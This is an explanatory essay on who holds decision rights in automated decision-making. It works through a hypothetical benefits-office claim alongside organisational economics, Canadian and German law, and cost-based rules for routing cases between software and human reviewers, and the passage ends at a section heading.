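# Who decides in automated decision-making: allocating authority, delegating it, and reviewing the decisions made

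## What a decision right is and where decisions are made in an automated process

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make a decision about a person or organisation, or to produce output on which a person largely bases that decision. Lenders use it to assess credit, employers to shortlist applicants, courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and welfare agencies to judge claims. The software may be a checklist, a set of written rules or a neural network trained on past cases. Organisations adopt it to handle more cases at lower cost and to treat like cases alike, but it can also repeat one mistake across many people. For example, Australia's social security agency automated the detection and collection of overpayments in a scheme known as Robodebt, and pursued many people for money they did not owe.

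It is often hard to say whether "the computer" or "a person" made a decision in an automated process, because what looks like one decision is usually a series of decisions that different people make at different times.

### One claim in a benefits office

A hypothetical benefits office receives 10,000 claims a month. A model scores each claim from 0 to 100, and a higher score means the claim looks less likely to qualify. If the score is below the office's threshold of 70, the software drafts an award. Otherwise, it drafts a refusal and puts the claim in a queue for a caseworker. In a typical month, 8,000 claims fall below the threshold and 2,000 reach it. A caseworker signs every letter, whether award or refusal, and anyone refused can appeal to an independent body.

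One of the 10,000 claims comes from a cleaner whose employer has just halved her hours. The first decisions affecting her claim came before she made it. A ministry decided what the benefit is for and who qualifies. The office's director decided to buy a scoring model and to use it to cut wrong payments rather than, for example, to find people who are missing out. The policy unit proposed a threshold of 70 and the director agreed; at 80 the software would draft fewer refusals and let more doubtful claims through. A data team decided that the model would take earnings from the tax authority's record of the last three months, because that record is complete. This last decision matters most for the cleaner, because most of those three months came before her hours were cut. The record therefore overstates what she now earns, and her claim scores 74.

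The software drafts a refusal and a caseworker signs it. The payment system then withholds the money and posts the letter. This is a separate step that can go wrong even if the refusal is correct, since a faulty instruction could also stop another benefit the claimant still qualifies for. A month later, a quality team rereads a sample of closed claims, drawn by a method that somebody has chosen. If the claimant appeals, the appeal body can look at her payslips and order the office to pay, but it cannot change the threshold or make the data team use more recent earnings data. The director can do both, and can also switch the model off. The firm that supplies the model can change it through an update.

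So an automated process has at least eight points where people decide, and the caseworker's signature is one of them. People decide on the purpose, the threshold, the data, the outcome, its execution, the review, the appeal, and whether to change or shut down the system.

### Rights, principals and delegation

A decision right is the recognised authority to take a given step in a decision, such as setting the rule, choosing the outcome, overruling it or stopping the system. Because the authority must be recognised, a clerk who guesses the director's password has no right to change the threshold, even though the password makes it possible.

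Each decision right covers a particular action, and a job title is a poor guide to who holds which rights. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) lists eight actions over which authority may differ: proposing, recommending, executing, approving, redirecting, stopping, reassigning and escalating. In the research teams it describes, which mix people and AI systems, a "critic" may find a problem without having the authority to stop the work. Similarly, the benefits office's quality team may discover that the earnings data are out of date but still have to ask the director to act.

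*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) defines authority as the decision rights and expectations of compliance that an organisation attaches to machine outputs. This authority depends on how the outputs enter the organisation's procedures, so a score of 74 has none of its own. The score is advice if the office's handbook lets caseworkers question a draft refusal, but it is a decision if the payment system stops payment at 70 regardless of what anyone thinks.

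Delegation means giving another person or a system the authority to decide or act within limits, while remaining answerable for the result. The principal is the person or organisation that delegates, and on whose behalf the other decides. In the benefits office, the ministry is the director's principal, and the director in turn delegates to caseworkers and, through the threshold, to software. The cleaner is not a principal here, although the decision is about her.

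Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, uses "stacked delegation" to describe an organisation handing judgement to a commercial AI model whose limits the vendor has already fixed in training. The organisation can rewrite its instructions to the model and redesign the work around it, but it cannot loosen those limits. Park compared versions of Meta's Llama model from before and after such training and found the later version much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances gave a legitimate reason to. A simple scoring model with an adjustable threshold gives the office more control than a language model that writes the decision would.

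### Why one party should not take every step

The standard argument for dividing a decision comes from the economics of the firm. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, break the decision process into four steps: initiation (making proposals), ratification (choosing which proposals to adopt), implementation (carrying them out), and monitoring (measuring how well the decision makers performed and rewarding them accordingly). They group initiation and implementation as decision management, because the same people usually do both, and ratification and monitoring as decision control.

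The scheme fits the making of a rule as well as the handling of a single claim:

| Step | Setting the threshold | Deciding the cleaner's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | The policy unit proposes 70 | The software drafts a refusal |
| Ratification | The director agrees | A caseworker signs |
| Implementation | Technical staff enter 70 in the system | The payment system withholds the money and posts the letter |
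| Monitoring | An auditor counts wrong payments and wrong refusals | The quality team rereads a sample of closed claims |

Fama and Jensen argue for separating the management of decisions (proposing them and carrying them out) from their control (approving the proposals and grading the results). People who manage decisions with other people's money do not bear most of the loss when things go badly, which leaves them room to pursue their own ends. If they also control those decisions, little stops them from doing so. The separation still allows one person to manage some decisions and control others, as long as nobody has exclusive rights of both kinds over the same decision. Auditors apply the idea when they recommend that whoever bills customers should not receive or record the payments.

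Small, simple organisations are an exception when one or two people hold all the knowledge that the decisions require. Letting those people handle every step is cheaper, and the safeguard is that they own the business, so they bear the losses from their own bad decisions. Fama and Jensen expect even small nonprofits to divide the steps, because the people who run them do not bear the financial consequences.

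Their theory covers only private organisations that depend on voluntary contracts, so applying it to a public benefits office is an analogy. It is a fairly close one, because when a refusal is wrong, the cleaner goes without money while the caseworker and the director lose little. The analogy is weaker for software, because a model has no career to advance, though the firm that sells it and the manager who bought it may have a lot to gain from its success. A simpler reason for dividing the steps holds whatever anyone's motives are. Suppose the software drafted, approved and carried out the refusals, and the office then measured the error rate by comparing each refusal with the same three-month earnings record. The cleaner's refusal would count as correct, because the check would contain the same mistake as the decision.

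Dividing the steps has a price, as Fama and Jensen acknowledge. It also achieves little unless the person who ratifies knows enough to refuse.

### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over the decision "real authority". People with formal authority often lack real authority. Shareholders have limited control over their board, top executives may dominate the board, and executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose. This happens mostly because of differences in information. A superior can always reverse a subordinate's decision, but has good reason not to when the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same things, since the superior may well pick something worse. Superiors with too many decisions to make also lose real authority, because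 they have no time to learn about each one and end up endorsing many projects that they would have turned down had they known more. Aghion and Tirole analyze this with a formal model in which the superior and the subordinate each choose how much effort to put into gathering information.

The benefits office has ten caseworkers, each with 100 hours a month for examining claims. A proper examination takes 40 minutes, so together they can examine 1,500 claims a month, but they sign 10,000 letters. Of these, 8,000 are draft awards, which go out in batches. The other 2,000 claims go into a queue, where the caseworkers examine 1,500 and sign the remaining 500 refusals as the software drafted them. They work from the highest score down, so the 500 files that nobody opens, including the cleaner's with a score of 74, are the ones nearest the threshold for an award.

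Formally, the caseworkers decide all 10,000 claims. In practice, they have authority over at most 1,500, and control over the rest belongs to whoever set the threshold, chose the data and wrote the sorting rule. The office could reverse the order of the queue without changing anyone's formal rights. A caseworker would then open the cleaner's file, see her payslips and pay her, and 500 people with the highest scores would go unexamined instead.

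Zheng and colleagues see the same thing in research, where whoever controls which hypotheses, evidence or alternatives are put forward can shape a decision without any right to approve it. Park applies the point to managers, who may keep the formal sign-off while the real authority passes to a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) addresses the worker's side, namely whether the person who does the task can act on the AI's output or the output goes to a supervisor who holds the formal authority.

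Automating a company's official procedure can also leave out authority that people hold informally, because staff may not follow that procedure in practice. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) gives the example of an invented consumer-goods company that uses an AI agent to pre-approve discounts. The company configures the agent from the list of roles in its computer system. The agent correctly blocks a new regional director who lacks permission, but it cannot recognise that staff rely on someone else, who has no formal authority in the system, to make these decisions.

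Aghion and Tirole use "delegation" more narrowly than most organisations do. In their model, a principal who delegates gives up formal authority and can no longer overrule the agent. The director of the benefits office has kept that authority and could withdraw the software's permission to draft awards at any time.

### Degrees of automation, and the loop

Engineers have long treated automation as a matter of degree. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied the remote control of undersea vehicles in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, and a ten-level scale of automation is known by their names. At the lowest level, the computer gives no help. At successively higher levels, it offers a set of options, narrows them down, suggests one, carries out the suggestion if the human approves, or carries it out unless the human objects in time. Near the top, it acts and then informs the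 human, and at the tenth level it acts and ignores the human.

The benefits office automates some parts of its process more than others. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing it. Each can lie anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic, and one system can combine different levels. The office's software collects the earnings data and computes the score without anyone's involvement. The choice of outcome lies near the middle of the scale, since the software suggests an outcome and a caseworker approves it. Payment is automatic. Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. They would judge a design first by its effect on human performance, then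 by factors such as its reliability and how serious its consequences are.

According to *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), which deals with supply chains, research similarly has come to treat decision authority itself as a continuum, and increasingly treats its allocation as something to design. In *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, Dixon (2026) expresses the AI's degree of authority as a number, α, from 0 (no authority) to 1 (full delegation). The organisation's action is α times the AI's recommendation plus (1 − α) times the recommendation of an independently validated process. If the software proposed a monthly award of €400 and the office's own table gave €300, an α of 0.25 would produce €325. Dixon tests the formula on simulations and historical market data. It suits amounts of money but not yes-or-no decisions, which have no values in between. For those, the degree of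 authority has to be set by deciding who may overrule whom, and on which claims.

The everyday terms are much less precise. In the debate over autonomous weapons, a human "in the loop" must start the action, a human "on the loop" can abort it, and "out of the loop" means that no human takes part. By that test the benefits office has humans in the loop, because no letter leaves without a signature, but so would an office where caseworkers opened every file, telephoned employers and could suspend the model when its drafts looked wrong. Knowing that a human is in the loop is not enough to know who set the threshold, who ordered the queue or who can stop the system. Levels of automation have drawn a similar complaint. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* summarises a paper by David Kaber of North Carolina State University, who notes the criticism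 that they "do not identify responsibility for system outcomes".

Zheng and colleagues set a more demanding test, under which human approval is substantive only when the person can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and override or escalate the recommendation. The caseworkers may have all of these powers on paper, but with 8,500 claims a month they have no time to use them.

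If the cleaner knew how the office had reached its refusal, she might reasonably ask three questions. Who should decide each step, and which steps, if any, should software decide? How does authority pass from the ministry to the director, the caseworkers and the model, within what limits, and how can it be withdrawn? How could she, an appeal body or an outside auditor later check what happened to her claim and on whose authority?

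## Which kinds of decision to give to software

Organisations usually settle who should decide before any particular case arrives. The director of the benefits office decides whether software should judge claims like the cleaner's, without considering her claim in particular. Most published guidance takes the same approach, sorting decisions into classes by a few features and setting the amount of human involvement for each class.

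### Five tests

One such feature is ambiguity, or how far the data leave the answer open. A birth certificate settles an applicant's age, but sensible caseworkers can read the same facts and disagree about whether two people who share a flat live as a couple.

Ambiguity is easy to confuse with discretion, the freedom the law gives a decision maker to choose. If a rule lets the office waive small debts, the office has a choice even when it knows every fact. It has no choice about the couple, because the law allows only one answer, even if that answer is hard to find.

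How harmful or reversible a decision is depends on whose losses are counted. A wrongful refusal of €400 makes little difference to the ministry's accounts but could leave the cleaner unable to pay her rent. If she is evicted while she waits, the office can still reverse the refusal and pay the arrears, but that won't undo the eviction.

Decisions also differ in how easily anyone can check the result. A second clerk can recalculate a monthly payment in minutes. The office learns of wrongful refusals if the claimants appeal, but people who receive too much rarely complain, so it finds wrong awards only by looking for them. If the office chose which claimants to send on a training course, it might wait years to learn whether it had chosen well.

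These tests often conflict. Calculating a payment involves no discretion and is easy to check, which favours software, but a mistake can do serious harm. Any rule for sorting decisions therefore has to give some tests priority over others.

None of the five measures what people want. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, asked American online workers how much AI help they would want with 100 tasks, from none to full automation, and collected about ten responses per task. On average, respondents did not prefer full automation for any task. Their preferences correlated most strongly with trust in the machine and had no statistically significant correlation with the risk of the task. The survey predates today's language models, so preferences may have changed, but it suggests that a rule based on risk may not match what the public finds acceptable.

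### The AI Decision Matrix

*Designing Decision Rights for AI* (Sebastian, Weill and colleagues, 2026) sorts business decisions by ambiguity and risk. A wrong low-risk decision does little damage and is easy to undo, while a wrong high-risk decision has large financial, operational or reputational effects and is often harder to undo.

They also divide each decision into three activities. Framing means defining the problem, the constraints and what counts as success. Acting covers gathering information, comparing options, authorising one and carrying it out. Learning means monitoring the outcomes, answering for them and improving the system. The matrix allocates these activities differently in each of its four cells:

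| Class of decision | Ambiguity | Risk | Approach | Allocation of the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Low | Low | Automate | People frame the decision in advance. Software acts and learns, and a human process owner watches for patterns. |
| Consequential | Low | High | Manage | People set the risk tolerance and limits, monitor the software and handle exceptions. A human risk owner can change the system. |
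| Exploratory | High | Low | Enable | People and software develop the framing together. People monitor the action, and those using the software do the learning. |
| Strategic | High | High | Lead | Executives own the framing and the learning. Software supports the action. |

The worked example is One New Zealand, a telecommunications company that was running more than fifty AI agents (software that plans and carries out multi-step tasks) in early 2026. One agent turns marketers' requests into database queries that pick out groups of customers, a task that counts as routine in the matrix. The agent cut the time for this work by 60%, but marketing teams still review the groups before a campaign starts.

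Upgrading a customer's plan is a consequential decision. The company's leaders decided that the software agent must never get a price wrong, and they use that limit to determine which customer interactions need a person. New agents start with small groups of customers. Writing campaign material is exploratory, since staff can discard a bad idea before anyone sees it. Balancing demand and capacity in the network is strategic. Fifteen agents analyse the data, but people lead the decision because it trades reliability against cost and customer experience. Every agent has a named business owner who is accountable for its results, such as the chief financial officer for an agent that reconciles financial accounts.

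The cleaner's refusal is hard to place in the matrix. The tax record holds three months of earnings and the income limit is fixed, so the decision looks unambiguous. One refusal also poses little financial or reputational risk to the office, which would make the decision routine. But if the effect on the cleaner counts, the decision is consequential, and somebody should monitor the software and handle exceptions such as a recent cut in hours. If the law refers only to "current earnings", somebody must also decide which weeks are current, so the decision is more ambiguous than it first looked. The matrix helps bring out such disagreements, but it cannot settle them.

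The briefing draws on thirty interviews with 27 executives at nine global companies in telecommunications, financial services, manufacturing and law. These interviews can show which distinctions managers find useful and how one company divides the work, but not whether companies using the matrix make fewer mistakes, because the study has no comparison group and does not measure the quality of decisions. One New Zealand's agents resolve more than 60% of customers' questions in its app, but that figure does not measure how many of the answers were right. The briefing gives no views from customers or front-line staff. One New Zealand approved the material about itself, and member companies fund the research centre. Sebastian and colleagues only predict the benefits of speed, lower risk and greater trust.

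Decisions in the example also move between cells. Marketing teams began by asking agents for content and are now developing campaigns that agents run from start to finish. Sebastian and colleagues describe this as a shift from exploratory to strategic decisions. In the network, where people are supposed to lead, the company has steadily let the software act on more of its own analysis.

Engin (2026), in *Human-AI Governance (HAIG)*, objects to fixed categories for this reason. Suppliers keep updating AI systems, so a system may behave quite differently after an organisation has approved it in a given category, and the same system can be harmless in one setting and need strict oversight in another. Engin proposes tracking authority, autonomy and accountability on separate scales, with thresholds at which oversight must change. That would fit the movement at One New Zealand better than four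 categories do, but nobody has yet studied the approach in real deployments over time, and Engin acknowledges that the scales still lack validated measures.

Simulation results lend some support to the idea that the effects of autonomy depend on the setting. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* tested agents in the beer distribution game, a standard exercise in which firms along a supply chain order stock from one another. The overall link between autonomy and cost was weak, but greater autonomy helped firms near the source of supply and harmed those closer to the customer.

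### Canada's impact levels

Canada's federal government sorts systems mainly by the harm they could do. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which first took effect in 2019, gives each system one of four impact levels, and the level determines how much people must take part in its decisions.

According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers software that replaces or assists human judgement at any point in an administrative decision, even when an official has the final word. One of the guide's examples is software that reviews applications for benefits and recommends approval or denial to an officer, as the benefits office's software does. The directive does not cover software that only performs calculations or applies clear legal criteria, such as a minimum age of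 18.

| Level | Likely impact of the decisions | Score | Human involvement (2023 text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; reversible and brief | 0–25% | Software may decide without direct human involvement |
| II | Moderate; probably reversible and short-term | 26–50% | Software may decide without direct human involvement |
| III | High; hard to reverse and ongoing | 51–75% | People must intervene at specific points and make the final decision |
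| IV | Very high; irreversible and perpetual | 76–100% | People must intervene at specific points and make the final decision |

Before use, a Level III system must have the approval of the deputy head of the department, and a Level IV system must have the approval of the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* records that the government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a draft from November 2024, kept the dividing line between Levels II and III but spelled out the duties on each side. At the two lower levels, people would take part in quality assurance and could override the software. At the two upper levels, they would also have to review its output for accuracy and appropriateness. That addition would matter a good deal for the benefits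 office, because a caseworker who signs a refusal without opening it arguably makes the final decision but has not reviewed anything for accuracy.

Departments find a system's level by completing a questionnaire. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated in May 2026, describes 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. The level measures more than the harm a wrong decision would do, because answers about the decision's impact, including its duration and reversibility, account for at most 52 of the 169 risk points, while answers about data account for up to 55.

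If a department earns at least 80% of the safeguard points, it deducts 15% from its risk score. Suppose the benefits office scores 90 risk points, or 53%, which is Level III. With 62 safeguard points it qualifies for the deduction, which lowers its score to 76.5 points, or 45%, and moves the system to Level II. Software could then refuse claims without direct human involvement, although a wrongful refusal would hurt the cleaner just as much as before. The deduction is defensible because good safeguards make wrongful refusals less likely, but it means that a department can remove the requirement for human involvement by adding safeguards. The guide also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer, so a system can be given a lower level because the department lacks information about it.

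### Germany's line at discretion

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, reproduced in Lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, has been in force since 2017. It allows an authority to issue an administrative act (a binding official decision in an individual case) entirely by automatic means if a legal provision permits this and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion here means a choice among legal consequences, such as whether to waive a debt. A margin of assessment is latitude in judging whether the legal conditions are met, as when an examiner grades a paper.

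The law must permit full automation and the decision must involve no discretion or margin of assessment, so an authority cannot fully automate a decision just because it is simple. For example, *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* (Gesetze Bayern) permits regional broadcasters to issue broadcasting fee notices fully automatically, but only where there is no discretion or margin of assessment.

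Birner's *Verwaltungsautomatisierung nach dem Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Besteuerungsverfahrens* examines section 35a together with the parallel provisions for tax and social benefits. The tax code describes full automation in different words, but the two phrases are meant to be synonymous, according to *Germany* (2026), a survey of the country's law on automated administration. Finland likewise bars automating decisions that need case-by-case judgement.

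The reason for such a line is that a program can follow a rule of the form "if these facts hold, this consequence follows". When the law gives officials a purpose and lets them choose the consequence, there is no complete rule to program. A model trained on past decisions could predict what officials would probably choose, but the law requires them to choose for the case before them.

Section 35a's test helps in analysing the cleaner's claim, although a German benefits office would come under the social-benefits provision. If the law sets an income limit and bases it on earnings over the last three months, the refusal involves no discretion. Once a legal provision permits it, software could issue the refusal alone, even if those earnings are a poor guide to the current income of someone whose hours have just been cut. If the law instead lets officials choose a fairer period when earnings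 change suddenly, the test would rule out full automation. A legislature can therefore make full automation possible by removing that choice from the law, which would disadvantage claimants in unusual circumstances.

In the benefits office, the data team has in effect already made the choice. It set the software to use three months of earnings for everybody, where officials might have decided differently for different people. Software always looks free of discretion once its settings are fixed, so anyone applying a discretion test should compare the software with the law.

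Section 35a covers only acts issued entirely by automatic means, which further limits the test. As worded, the section does not cover a process in which a caseworker signs every letter, even if the caseworker reads very few of the files.

### Decisions that stay with people however good the software is

All of these rules allow more automation as software improves or laws change. In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) argue that no improvement in software would justify delegating some government decisions to it. They define this "non-delegable core" as decisions that involve fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences, or moral judgement in context that nobody can fully specify in advance. Their examples include bail decisions, child protection referrals and welfare determinations in individual cases.

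The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued in the 1970s that computers should never make certain decisions because they lack compassion and wisdom. That argument weakens if machines come to produce equally wise decisions. Engin and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving open whether human judgement is better and relying instead on a distinction between being answerable and being accountable. A system is answerable if others can log its outputs, inspect its logic and audit its performance. Accountability requires someone who bears responsibility for using authority and whom others can sanction, remove or overrule. They argue that a legitimate government decision needs an unbroken chain of authorisation ending with such a person, and that software cannot be that person. For decisions in the core, a human must therefore take part in making the decision, not just supervise from a distance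 or review the results afterwards.

They also expect the pressure to delegate to grow as systems improve, because the better a system performs, the harder it is for an official to justify questioning its decisions. Their example is Robodebt, where the agency gradually removed human review of the automated debt notices. Hundreds of thousands of the debts later proved unlawful, and it took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable.

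Engin and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people wrote the rules, so decisions under those rules are already human decisions. They reply that the core consists of decisions for which rules written in advance are inadequate, so the people who wrote the rules have not decided the cases they did not foresee. The second is that another AI could check the first. They reply that this makes the chain of authorisation longer but still does not connect it to a person. The third, which they consider the strongest, is that well-designed algorithms can be more consistent than a human bureaucracy, and easier to inspect and contest. They accept that these gains are real, but say that they improve what the system does without making anyone answerable for it.

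The reply about rules is convincing only for decisions in the core that need moral judgement in context. A decision can also belong to the core because it affects a fundamental right, and some decisions of that kind follow clear rules. If the law fixes both the income limit and the three-month period, the people who wrote it foresaw, or could have foreseen, how it would apply to the cleaner. Engin and colleagues leave the exact boundary in welfare for others to work out.

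The boundary of the core determines how many caseworkers the office needs. If every claim belongs to the core, caseworkers must examine all 10,000. At 40 minutes each, that takes about 6,670 hours a month, or 67 caseworkers where the office now has ten. If only refusals belong to it, the 2,000 draft refusals take about 1,330 hours, which 14 caseworkers could manage. There is a reasonable case for the narrower reading, since an award rarely deprives anyone of a right. But some awards are too low, and others create a debt that the office will later demand back. An office that chose the narrower reading would have to have people decide on those demands too.

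Involving a person in every refusal would still not reveal everything that goes wrong. A welfare system can disadvantage one group over thousands of decisions without anyone intending it, even if each decision can be appealed. Engin and colleagues therefore want institutions to monitor accumulated effects as well. In the benefits office, somebody would have to notice that people whose hours have recently fallen make up an unusually large share of the refusals.

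### Comparing software with the people it would replace

On the opposing side, the legal scholars Cary Coglianese and Alicia Lai point out in *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (2022) that human judgement suffers from fatigue, bias and inconsistency. They conclude that officials should compare software with existing human practice for each use, and adopt the software where it does demonstrably better. Aziz Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), finds no general justification for such a right.

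The office could run such a comparison by giving 200 closed claims to two caseworkers who work separately. Suppose they disagree on 30. Each of these claims has one correct answer in law, so at least one caseworker is wrong each time they disagree. That makes at least 30 errors in 400 judgements, or 7.5%. Suppose a panel then checks the software's answers to the same 200 claims against payslips and finds 12 errors, or 6%. On these invented figures, insisting on a human decision would mean more wrong decisions. Engin and colleagues partly concede the point, saying that a government also fails the public if it declines to use a system that would materially improve outcomes.

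The average could still mislead the office about the cleaner. If 16 of the 200 claimants had recently lost working hours, and all 12 of the software's errors were among them, the software would be wrong for three-quarters of that group. Caseworkers' mistakes are more likely to be spread across different groups, although a shared prejudice or a badly written handbook can concentrate them too. A fair comparison has to look at different kinds of claim separately, and here it might favour software for stable earnings and caseworkers for earnings that have just changed. The office would need to know in advance which groups to examine, and 16 claimants are too few to support a firm conclusion.

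Even a perfect comparison would not answer the argument from accountability, because an error rate does not identify who is responsible for an error. The two sides disagree most sharply on whether a person can answer for a decision without having taken part in it. Engin and colleagues describe an older system of government in which a minister was personally responsible for every decision made under their authority, including many they never saw. If that was real accountability, the director could perhaps answer for the software's refusals in the same way. The likely reply is that a civil servant made each of those decisions and could also be called to account. With software, the first person who can be called to account is the director, who knows nothing about the cleaner.

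That reply is convincing only if the person involved has examined the case. The caseworker who signed the cleaner's refusal without opening her file could say no more about it than the director could. If the office can afford to have caseworkers read every refusal, the cleaner gets someone who has seen her payslips and can explain the decision. The decision may also be more accurate, but that depends on how often caseworkers who open a file correct the software's mistakes and how often they overturn its correct answers.

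## Sending each case to a person or to the machine

An office can split a class of decisions between software and people, letting the software decide the claims it usually gets right and giving the rest to caseworkers. Routing means sending each case to one or the other according to a stated rule. The software produces an answer and an estimate of the chance that the answer is wrong. The rule then compares the expected loss from accepting that answer with the expected loss from sending the claim for review, and the claim goes wherever the expected loss is lower.

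### Where the threshold comes from

Suppose a wrong decision in the benefits office costs €1,000, counting the harm to the claimant as well as the work of putting it right. A review costs €100 in caseworkers' time, and reviewers get 5% of claims wrong. If the software's chance of error on a claim is p, letting it decide costs p × €1,000 on average. A review costs €100 plus 5% of €1,000, or €150, whatever p is. The software should therefore decide when p is below 15%. In general, it should decide when

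p < (cost of a review ÷ cost of a wrong decision) + reviewer's error rate

This is a version of Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow derived in 1970 for pattern-recognition systems that may decline to answer. In its usual form, the loss from declining is a fraction c of the loss from an error, and the system should answer only if its most likely answer has a probability above 1 − c. For the office, c is 0.15. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a yes-or-no question with c at 0.2. The system answers yes if the probability of yes is above 0.8, answers no if it is below 0.2, and declines to answer in between. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, so the office needs to know only whether a claim's chance of error is above or below 15%.

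The threshold can differ from claim to claim, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule with a separate cost for declining to decide each case. If a claim with foreign documents takes twice as long to review, the software should decide it if its chance of error is no more than 25%. Making mistakes more expensive lowers the threshold, but never below the reviewer's own 5% chance of error, because below that point a review makes a mistake more likely. The formula doesn't include the value of having a person who can answer for the decision, which was Engin and colleagues' reason for wanting people to take part.

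### The office's monthly costs

Suppose the software is wrong on 2% of the 8,000 draft awards and 20% of the 2,000 draft refusals. If a person signs a file without opening it, the decision counts as the software's, because signing this way catches no mistakes.

| Arrangement | Draft awards | Draft refusals | Monthly total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software decides every claim | €160,000 | €400,000 | €560,000 |
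| Caseworkers review every claim | €1,200,000 | €300,000 | €1,500,000 |
| Software decides awards, caseworkers review refusals | €160,000 | €300,000 | €460,000 |
| The same, with time for only 1,000 reviews | €160,000 | €350,000 | €510,000 |

Routing only the draft refusals to a person is the cheapest arrangement, and it saves far more compared with reviewing every case than compared with reviewing none. A draft refusal costs €200 on average without review and €150 with it, so each review saves €50. Reviewing a draft award costs €150 and avoids an expected loss of €20, so skipping that review saves €130.

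An average error rate of 20% may hide large differences between refusals, so the office's costs depend on which ones it reviews as well as how many. Suppose that the 1,000 refusals with scores nearest the cut-off of 70 are wrong 30% of the time, and the 1,000 with the highest scores only 10%. The office should then review the first group and leave the second to the software, which would bring the total cost down to €410,000. But its caseworkers start with the highest scores. With time for 1,000 reviews, they would review only the group with fewer errors. The total would then be €610,000, which is €50,000 more than with no reviews.

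### What has to be true for the rule to work

The error estimates must be calibrated, meaning that about 20% of the claims with an estimated error chance of 20% are decided wrongly. The office's score indicates how unlikely a claim is to qualify, not how likely the decision is to be wrong, so the office would have to check a sample of past claims at each score and count the mistakes. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and referrals when the probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of answer. The office could set one for awards and another for refusals.

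Separate thresholds would not catch every confident mistake. If the cleaner had earned a little more before her employer cut her hours, the same out-of-date record might have given her a score of 95. The estimated chance of error would then be low, so the software would wrongly refuse her without a review.

The rule also needs a figure for the cost of a mistake, and that figure determines which claimants' cases a caseworker reviews. If the ministry counts only the €400 in its own accounts, the threshold rises to 30% and no caseworker reviews a refusal with a 20% chance of error. If it puts the cost at €5,000 because some claimants will lose their homes, the threshold falls to 7%.

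Finally, the calculation assumes that every reviewer has the same fixed error rate. If the rate were 10% instead of 5%, a reviewed claim would cost €200 and reviewing the refusals would save nothing. Reliability can change by more than that in a single morning. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, fell from about 83% early in the morning to about 72% late in the morning. Reviewers may also work differently when a machine has already given an answer, in which case an error rate measured without the machine no longer applies.

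### Learning when the person errs

Claims that are difficult for software may be difficult for people too. Suppose two draft refusals each have a 20% chance of being wrong. One claimant has payslips, which caseworkers misread 2% of the time, so a review costs €120 on average, including the cost of mistakes. The other is self-employed and has invoices, and caseworkers get these claims wrong 25% of the time, which raises the average cost to €350. A rule that uses the reviewers' average error rate sends both claims to a caseworker, but only the first should go, because caseworkers are more likely than the software to get the second wrong.

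Learning to defer is a method of training a model to make this distinction. The idea goes back to *Predict Responsibly* (2017), which, according to Mou and colleagues, found that allowing for the reviewer's strengths and biases can improve both accuracy and fairness. In its basic form, the method sends a case to the person if they are at least as likely as the model to be right. This leaves out the cost of the review, which the office would have to add.

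*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows how to train a model that can either answer a case or defer to a human expert. The method adds "defer" to the model's possible answers. Training rewards the correct answer, and also rewards "defer" whenever the expert was right about the same case. In use, the model gives whichever answer scores highest. The training measure is "consistent", which means that, given enough data, the model that does best on it also leads to the fewest mistakes by the model and expert combined.

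This needs past cases for which the office knows both the caseworker's answer and the correct one. The office has no such records for draft awards, because caseworkers sign those without opening them. To find out how well its caseworkers judge awards, it would have to pay for reviews of a random sample, even though those reviews are not worth doing under the cost rule.

The same approach can choose among reviewers. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tested a method on small photographs, using three simulated experts who repeated labels that real people had given. The comparison rule let the model answer when its confidence was at least 50% and otherwise picked an expert at random. The learned method was more accurate, partly because it sent pictures to the experts who were better at labelling them. Mou and colleagues' method also considers whether an expert has recently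 been right. It beat ordinary learning to defer at classifying images, reading chest X-rays and detecting hate speech. These experts were simulated too. In an office the feedback would be much poorer, because the system learns about a reviewer only from the cases it sends to that reviewer, and only if somebody later establishes the right answer.

A model that has learned when to defer also makes it harder to see who decides how cases are split between software and people. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) offers a partial remedy. Its model answers yes, no or "to be decided", and a recorded policy outside the model sets the thresholds for acting on those answers. An operator can send more cases to review by changing the policy, without retraining the model, and an auditor can look up which thresholds applied.

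### Rules written by people

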